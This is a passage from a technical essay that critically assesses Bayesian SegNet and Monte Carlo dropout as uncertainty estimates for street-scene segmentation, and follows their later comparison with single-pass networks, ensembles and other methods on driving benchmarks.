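Accuracy rose for seven of the 11 classes. It fell for buildings, trees, sky and road, which cover much of a typical frame, so global accuracy fell too. This is probably a good trade for a car, although mislabelled road pixels can make it detect obstacles that aren't there. Oddly, the small Bayesian SegNet-Basic found more of the cyclist pixels (69.6%) than the full network.

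*Bayesian SegNet* reports that a single pass took 35 ms on a Titan X graphics card and ten samples took 90 ms. Ten samples took less than three times as long as one pass because the card can process copies of the image in parallel. The accuracy figures, however, don't come from ten-sample runs. Sampling overtook weight averaging in global accuracy after about six samples and kept improving until about 40. If each extra pass takes about 6 ms, as the two timings imply, 50 samples would take about a third of a second.

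It is also unclear what image size the 35 ms refers to. In Kendall's thesis, plain SegNet takes 28 ms for a 224×224-pixel image and 94 ms for a 500×500 one, so a CamVid frame would take around 70 ms. The "real time" claim therefore seems to hold only for small images or few samples.

### Did modelling uncertainty make the labels better?

According to the abstract, modelling uncertainty improves performance by 2–3% across several networks. The 12.9-point gain on CamVid looks much larger, but it may not all come from Monte Carlo dropout. Bayesian SegNet was trained with dropout and also averaged many random passes at test time, whereas SegNet did neither, and only the averaging needs Monte Carlo dropout.

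The placement experiment separates the effect of training with dropout from the effect of sampling. SegNet-Basic scored 46.4% mIoU without dropout, 55.7% when trained with central dropout and run once in the ordinary way, and 55.8% with 50 samples. Training with dropout therefore accounts for 9.3 of the 9.4 points gained. Across the six placements, sampling raised mIoU three times and lowered it three times, and the largest change was a loss of 2.7 points. Sampling did a little better on global accuracy, raising the central version from 81.1% to 81.6%.

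This is what one would expect if the main problem was overfitting. Central dropout cut the gap between SegNet-Basic's training and test scores from 46 points to 30. The *Bayesian SegNet* poster calls the method "especially effective for small datasets", and the full network's gains do shrink as the data grow, as they would with an ordinary remedy for overfitting. The gain was 12.9 points with CamVid's 367 training images, 8.6 with 5,285 indoor images from the SUN RGB-D dataset, and 1.4 with about 12,000 photographs of everyday objects from Pascal VOC.

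A later result weakens the indoor evidence for sampling. Bayesian SegNet scored 30.7% on indoor scenes, against 22.1% for the SegNet of the time. But when Badrinarayanan and colleagues trained plain SegNet with dropout and class balancing, it reached 32.1% without any sampling. They used larger images, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little reason to think that sampling explains Bayesian SegNet's higher score.

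Better evidence for sampling comes from networks that other groups had already trained with dropout. Kendall and his co-authors downloaded two of them, ran each with 50 samples and sent the results to the Pascal VOC test server. FCN's score rose from 62.2% to 65.4%. The score of Dilation Network, which spaces out each filter's inputs so that it covers a wider area, rose from 71.3% to 73.1%. They didn't retrain either network, so dropout in training can't explain these gains.

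Kendall's thesis lists the same 62.2% for FCN in a table of scores gathered from other groups' work, so this baseline may have been taken from a publication instead of measured by running the downloaded network with dropout off. If so, some of the 3.2 points could reflect a difference between the published network and the downloaded copy.

DenseNet, the newest network in the comparison, gained almost nothing. The 2017 conference version of *Bayesian SegNet* added this network, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, and reported a rise from 66.9% to 67.2%. Its abstract nevertheless includes DenseNet among the networks that improved by 2–3%. Even the 0.3-point gain may be too high, because the 66.9% comes from the original designers' version. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), by Kendall and Gal, used a new implementation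 that was already 0.2 points better, and compared with that baseline, sampling added 0.1 points.

Gal and Ghahramani had found a much bigger effect with convolutional networks. When they put dropout after every layer of LeNet, a small image classifier, weight averaging did very badly, but sampling from the same trained network beat every alternative. They suspected that pooling interferes with weight averaging. Their design applies dropout before pooling, whereas Bayesian SegNet's encoders apply it afterwards, which may be why weight averaging works so well in Bayesian SegNet. With established classifiers, sampling lowered error rates by only 0.05 to 0.24 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and not at all on the much larger ImageNet.

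Sampling sometimes raises accuracy by a point or two, but often makes no measurable difference. The large improvement on CamVid came from using dropout during training, which adds no computation at test time. Running the network 50 times therefore has to be justified by the uncertainty estimates it produces.

### How well the uncertainty finds mistakes

The 2015 version of *Bayesian SegNet* tests this in a table that ranks pixels by uncertainty and gives the accuracy of the most confident ones. On CamVid, the network was right on 99.7% of the most confident tenth of pixels, 98.5% of the most confident half, 89.5% of the most confident nine tenths and 86.7% of all pixels. The paper concludes that the uncertainty is "an effective measure of confidence in prediction".

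Those groups overlap, which hides what happens among the doubtful pixels. Simple subtraction separates them. Out of every 100 pixels, 13.3 are wrong. The most confident 90 contain 10.5% of 90, or 9.45 errors, which leaves 3.85 errors among the last ten. The same method gives the other rows:

| CamVid pixels, by confidence | Accuracy | Errors per 100 pixels overall | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
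| Most certain 50% | 98.5% | 0.75 | 6% |
| Next 40% | 78% | 8.70 | 65% |
| Least certain 10% | 62% | 3.85 | 29% |

The least certain tenth of pixels is wrong about 38% of the time, nearly three times the overall rate, but contains only about 29% of the errors. A random tenth would contain 10% of them, and a perfect ranking would capture only 75%, because more than a tenth of all pixels are wrong. In an average CamVid frame, flagging the least certain tenth would mark about 17,000 pixels, of which about 10,600 would be correctly classified, and would miss about 16,000 misclassified pixels.

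The most certain end of the ranking is more useful than the least certain end. If a pixel labelled "road" is in the most certain half, a planner can reasonably rely on that label, at least on streets like these. The ranking is weaker indoors, where the least certain tenth of pixels is wrong 57% of the time but contains only 23% of the errors, and even the most certain half is wrong 7.7% of the time.

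A more serious gap is that the table doesn't compare sampling with the highest softmax probability from a single pass, which also ranks pixels by confidence, without extra computation. The only direct comparison is a set of pictures of one scene. Kendall's thesis later used DenseNet on CamVid to compare calibration, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. Sampling alone did slightly worse than the ordinary network, with a mean squared error of 0.007 against 0.005. Calibration is a different test from ranking, but this result gives no reason to assume that sampling would have ranked pixels better.

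The 2017 version omits the confidence table and the timings. It keeps two graphs of average uncertainty by class, in which uncertainty is low for common, easy classes such as sky and road and high for rare, difficult ones such as signs and cyclists. These can't show whether the system distinguishes a correctly labelled cyclist from a mislabelled one, because a fixed rule to distrust every cyclist label would produce much the same graphs.

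### What makes a pixel uncertain

From the output images, Kendall and his co-authors identified three main causes of high uncertainty. The first is a boundary between classes, such as the edge of the pavement, where it is unclear exactly which pixel is the last one in a class. The second is an object that is hard to see because it is far away or partly hidden. The third is classes that look alike, such as cyclists and pedestrians on the road, chairs and sofas indoors, or cats and dogs in Pascal VOC.

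At least the first of these looks more like data uncertainty than model uncertainty. More training images would not settle where an ambiguous edge lies, or add detail to a distant cyclist only a few pixels tall. The 2017 version presents the variance as model uncertainty, which it describes as necessary for safety because it helps to recognise examples unlike the training data. In practice the variance seems to reflect both kinds of uncertainty.

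Neither version tested that safety claim. Each network was tested on images from the dataset it had trained on, so the CamVid network was tested only on CamVid's streets, cameras and lighting. Running it on KITTI, where the first SegNet had failed, or on a snowy road would have shown whether the variance rose. The conference paper's conclusion mentions a demonstration of active learning, in which the network's uncertainty determines which images people label next, but the paper contains no such experiment. Kendall later trained a DenseNet on CamVid and tested it on photographs of rooms.

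## From pixel uncertainty to driving safety: the argument and the later tests

A self-driving car's software is usually a chain of components. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates how other road users will move, and a planner decides what to do. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues, including Kendall and Cipolla, argued that each component should pass on its uncertainty along with its output, so that the planner can allow for mistakes earlier in the chain.

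### Passing on probabilities instead of labels

Their main example is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the self-driving car's path. The perception system detects the car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If perception passes on only its best guess, the prediction component receives no sign that the car might turn.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose perception gives a 30% chance that the indicator is flashing, and that cars turn 90% of the time when it is and 5% of the time when it isn't. A hard label of "not flashing" leads to a predicted 5% chance of a turn. Passing on the probabilities gives

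$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.305$$

or about 30%. A planner that slows down whenever the chance of a turn exceeds 10% would slow down only in the second case.

An ordinary softmax could also supply the 30% in this example, so a Bayesian network isn't strictly necessary. The case for using one depends on whether its probabilities are more trustworthy, especially in unfamiliar scenes. McAllister and colleagues preferred Bayesian networks on theoretical grounds, arguing that the uncertainties from alternatives such as ensembles "cannot necessarily be combined together in a meaningful way" along a chain of components, but they ran no experiment to support this.

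Kendall and Gal also pointed to a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a trailer. They thought the perception system had mistaken the white trailer for bright sky and passed the mistake on to the planner. They wrote that a high uncertainty on that label would probably have helped avoid the disaster. This is conjecture. In the statement Kendall quoted in the essay *Deep Learning Is Not Good Enough*, the manufacturer said only that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer against the sky. A network can be confidently wrong on every dropout pass, and neither paper tested one on a scene like this.

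The essay's full title continues "We Need Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI", and Kendall's conference slides for *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* end with nearly the same slogan, applied to autonomous vehicles.

McAllister and colleagues were more cautious about what the methods could already do. Passing on a set of samples was of limited use in real time, and nobody had found a good compact substitute. Existing approximations could understate the variance because they assumed too much independence. As far as they knew, nobody had studied how to predict a scene's future from uncertain inputs. They also thought researchers were measuring the wrong thing. Missed objects and false alarms matter more for a car than the exact position of a boundary, so a better mIoU does not necessarily make the system safer.

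### Two kinds of uncertainty in one network

Bayesian SegNet's variance mixed model uncertainty with data uncertainty. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal tried to estimate the two separately. They used Monte Carlo dropout for model uncertainty and had the network learn data uncertainty as an extra output.

For each pixel, the network produces the usual class scores $f$ and a noise level $\sigma$ for each score. Training adds random noise to the scores many times and averages the resulting probabilities:

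$$\hat x_t = f + \sigma\,\epsilon_t, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}(\hat x_t)_c\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is a random draw from a standard bell curve and $c$ is the correct class. The network can learn $\sigma$ without uncertainty labels, because a suitable $\sigma$ lowers the loss. Take a pixel with two possible classes, where the network scores the wrong one 4 points higher. Without noise, the right class gets a probability of 0.018 and the loss is 4.0. With $\sigma = 4$, the average probability rises to about 0.25 and the loss falls to 1.4. If the right class scored 4 points higher instead, the same noise would raise the loss from 0.02 to 0.29. The loss is therefore lowest when $\sigma$ is high on pixels the network often gets wrong and low elsewhere, which also reduces the influence of badly labelled pixels on training.

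The gains in mIoU were small:

| | CamVid | NYUv2 (indoor, 40 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 67.1% | 36.5% |
| With data uncertainty | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| With model uncertainty | 67.2% | 36.7% |
| With both | 67.5% | 37.3% |

Kendall and Gal reported an improvement of 1–3% across their experiments, which included depth estimation. On CamVid the gain was 0.4 points. Most of that gain came from modelling data uncertainty, which adds almost nothing to the running time. Model uncertainty was slow to compute. Their DenseNet took 150 ms per image, and because it has dropout throughout, 50 samples often took 50 times as long, or 7.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 100 metres in that time.

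Their more important experiment varied the training data and then tested the CamVid network on indoor scenes. *Bayesian SegNet* lacked this kind of test. The table gives averages over all test pixels, with data uncertainty as an entropy and model uncertainty as the variance of the scores, in thousandths.

| Training images | Test images | mIoU | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
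| A quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 57.2% | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 62.9% | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 67.5% | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| A quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | n/a | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | n/a | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Model uncertainty fell as the training data grew, and it was nearly nine times higher on rooms than on streets. This is good evidence that dropout sampling responds to unfamiliar images. But data uncertainty also more than doubled on the rooms, although Kendall and Gal concluded that it does not rise on unfamiliar images. Their depth-estimation results fit that conclusion better. Data uncertainty stayed roughly level (0.485 on familiar scenes, 0.461 on unfamiliar ones), while model uncertainty rose from 2.78 to 4.87.

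A living room is also an easy case, since almost any measure should distinguish it from a street. On familiar images, the two kinds of uncertainty ranked pixels in much the same order, so the one that needs less computation found mistakes about as well as the other. A later paper, summarised on the *Bayesian Deep Learning* page of OATML, Gal's research group at Oxford, criticises the distinction itself. It finds "incoherence in existing discussions of these ideas" and warns that some popular measures can be poor estimators.

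### First tests on Cityscapes

Mukhoti and Gal (2018) made the missing comparison with a single ordinary pass in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*. They put four dropout layers in the middle of DeepLab-v3+, then one of the best segmentation networks, and divided the Cityscapes validation images into 4×4-pixel patches. A patch counted as accurate if more than half its pixels were right, and as uncertain if its entropy was above the average for the validation set. They measured the share of certain patches that were accurate, the share of inaccurate patches that were uncertain, and the share of all patches that were either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain.

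| Network | Right when certain | Uncertain when wrong | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single pass | 95.3% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.7% | 89.6% | 78.6% |
| Concrete dropout | 99.1% | 91.4% | 80.3% |

Concrete dropout, which Kendall helped devise, learns the dropout rates during training. Dropout at a fixed rate of 50% reduced mIoU by about a point (78.05%, against 79.14% for the standard network), while concrete dropout hardly reduced it.

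The dropout network seems to have caught more errors while flagging less of the image. If the scores come from one pooled count of patches, they imply that it flagged about 29% of patches and the ordinary network about 38%. The same arithmetic implies that about 9% of patches were mostly wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a pixel accuracy of 95.3%, so the count may include areas that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled. The comparison also lacks a dropout-trained network run once with dropout off, so it can't separate the benefit of sampling from the benefit of training with dropout.

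The three networks were about equally well calibrated once Mukhoti and Gal applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one constant. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was then 1.6–1.8 percentage points for each network. That constant is nearly enough for anyone who only needs the stated probabilities to be right on average on familiar streets.

### Dropout against deep ensembles

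A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, and it uses their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, compared ensembles with dropout. They trained DeepLabv3 on 2,975 computer-generated street scenes and tested it on 500 real ones from Cityscapes, a shift that matters for driving. They trained 26 networks for the ensembles and eight for dropout, and used between one and 16 networks or dropout passes per prediction. This let them compare the methods at equal computation and see how much the results varied.

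Both methods ranked pixels better with more passes, but ensembles generally improved faster. With 16 passes, the dropout network was still somewhat overconfident, while the ensemble had become slightly underconfident, which is the safer error for a car. In a second task, filling in sparse depth measurements, extra passes improved the ensemble's calibration but worsened dropout's. Gustafsson and colleagues recommended ensembles as the new default, but acknowledged that careful tuning might close the gap on individual tasks.

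They attribute this to the many quite different ways a neural network can fit the same data. Separate training runs tend to find different solutions, whereas dropout produces variations on one. The drawback of an ensemble is that every member has to be trained. At test time the two methods need about the same amount of computation per pass, and neither suits a car that needs an answer within a fraction of a second.

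### Objects the network has never seen

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, came closest to testing the original safety claim. They added objects that Cityscapes has no class for, such as cows, sofas and boats, to street scenes. In one case an ordinary network confidently labelled a tiger as a person. A second set of images, Lost & Found, shows real objects on real roads. The benchmark scores how well a method's uncertainty identifies the pixels of these unfamiliar objects. The score is average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that belong to such an object, averaged over different thresholds.

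| Method | Pasted objects | Real objects | mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.5% | 0.3% | n/a |
| Softmax entropy, single pass | 15.4% | 2.9% | 80.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 48.7% | 9.8% | 73.8% |
| Training with an extra "unknown" class | 45.0% | 10.3% | 70.4% |
| Dirichlet network | 31.3% | 34.3% | 70.5% |
| Density of internal features | 62.1% | 4.3% | 80.3% |

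The Dirichlet network learns a separate measure of unfamiliarity, and the density method estimates how unusual a pixel's internal features are compared with those from training. Dropout was at least three times as precise as softmax entropy on both sets, and it was trained without any examples of unknown objects. This supports Kendall's claim that a standard network's confidence is a poor guide to whether something is unfamiliar.

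The dropout method falls far short of a working safety device. To catch 95% of the real objects' pixels, it also had to flag 38.5% of the ordinary ones. On a full Cityscapes frame of two million pixels, that would mean about 800,000 wrongly flagged pixels. Retraining with dropout also lowered mIoU by 6.5 points, much more than in Mukhoti and Gal's experiment. Blum and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was accurate enough for safety-critical use. The methods' ranking also changed so much between pasted and real objects that success on artificial anomalies was weak evidence of success on a road.

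### Whether the spread is a posterior

Critics of Monte Carlo dropout object that its spread is not a true posterior, which should narrow as evidence accumulates. Suppose a single unit has an input of 1 and a learned weight of $m$, and dropout switches it off half the time. Its output is then $m$ or 0 with equal probability, and its variance is $m^2/4$, a formula that does not include the number of training examples.

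In a full network, training can still reduce the spread by changing the weights. In Kendall and Gal's experiment, four times as much CamVid data lowered the model uncertainty by only 31%. In a simple statistical model, the same increase would cut the posterior variance by about three quarters. Deep networks needn't follow that rule, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

Gustafsson and colleagues tested the approximation more directly on two toy problems. The networks were small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that comes close to the true posterior. Ensembles came consistently closer to its predictions than dropout did. On this evidence, ensembles were the better Bayesian approximation, although McAllister and colleagues had passed them over for lacking a principled way to combine uncertainties.

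Dropout can be useful to a planner without giving a true posterior, as long as its uncertainty warns when the labels are wrong. Researchers can measure this directly, as Mukhoti and Gal did, and dropout beat a single ordinary pass at flagging both errors and unfamiliar objects. But such tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. A real posterior might have justified trusting the uncertainty in untested conditions, but dropout's weak link to the posterior weakens that case.

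### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The networks in those early tests are now old, and current ones start from much better pretrained features. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, added a decoder to the pretrained encoder of SAM 2. With the largest encoder this reached 82.4% mIoU on Cityscapes, but they ran the uncertainty tests on the smallest, which reached 76.6%. They compared the plain network with four methods:

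- Monte Carlo dropout, with ten passes and a dropout rate of 20%
- a sub-ensemble, in which ten decoders share one encoder
- test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and resized copies of the image
- evidential learning, which trains the network to output its uncertainty in one pass

They reused two of Mukhoti and Gal's measures but set the threshold at each image's median uncertainty, so every method flagged about half the pixels and none could score better by flagging more. On Cityscapes, the sub-ensemble had the best calibration and the most useful uncertainty, but its mIoU was slightly lower and it ran much more slowly. The plain network was the fastest and already well calibrated, but its uncertainty was less useful than that of every method except evidential learning. Dropout sampling therefore still made a modern network's uncertainty more useful, though less so than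 the sub-ensemble's ten decoders did.

Other recent results mostly favor ensembles. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) tested U-Nets on MUAD, a driving dataset with 1,668 test images that differ from the training data. Ensembles of four networks scored best on most measures, ahead of dropout with ten passes. A "packed" ensemble also did well with a quarter of the parameters. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that raising the dropout rate improved calibration but made the labels less accurate.

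Smith and Ferrie's *U-SEG* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that any one method is best. They tried 39 configurations of dropout, test-time augmentation and earlier video frames on Mask2Former, with three encoders and both real and simulated driving scenes. Depending on the setting, sampling ranged from much worse than a single ordinary pass to about 75% better. A single pass was good enough for some purposes, and success with one dataset or encoder didn't guarantee success with another. An engineer would therefore have to test the uncertainty estimates again after changing the network or the city.

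Dropout remains common in research. *Better than Average* (2026) calls it widely used and computationally efficient, while *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes its repeated passes as too computationally demanding for small on-board computers. Both descriptions are fair because dropout takes much less computation than training several networks but much more than running one network once.

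### End-to-end driving at Wayve

The 2017 argument assumed a chain of separate components, but Kendall was already turning away from that design. The slides for *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* show a modular pipeline followed by the words "This doesn't scale…". They then propose a single network that turns camera video and satnav directions into driving commands. McAllister and colleagues explained the appeal with an example that applies directly to SegNet. A perception system trained on its own may learn to outline a cloud as carefully as the car ahead, whereas training the whole system on driving would teach it which parts of the scene matter.

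They still wanted such a network to predict segmentation, depth and motion along the way. These extra outputs reduce the driving data it needs and let engineers see what has gone wrong. Segmentation thus helps with training and inspection, and the planner no longer has to depend on a map of labels. The system still needs uncertainty estimates, but for the choice of what the car should do rather than for individual pixels.

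Kendall's company, Wayve, trains driving end to end. The public record does not show whether its cars use Monte Carlo dropout on the road.
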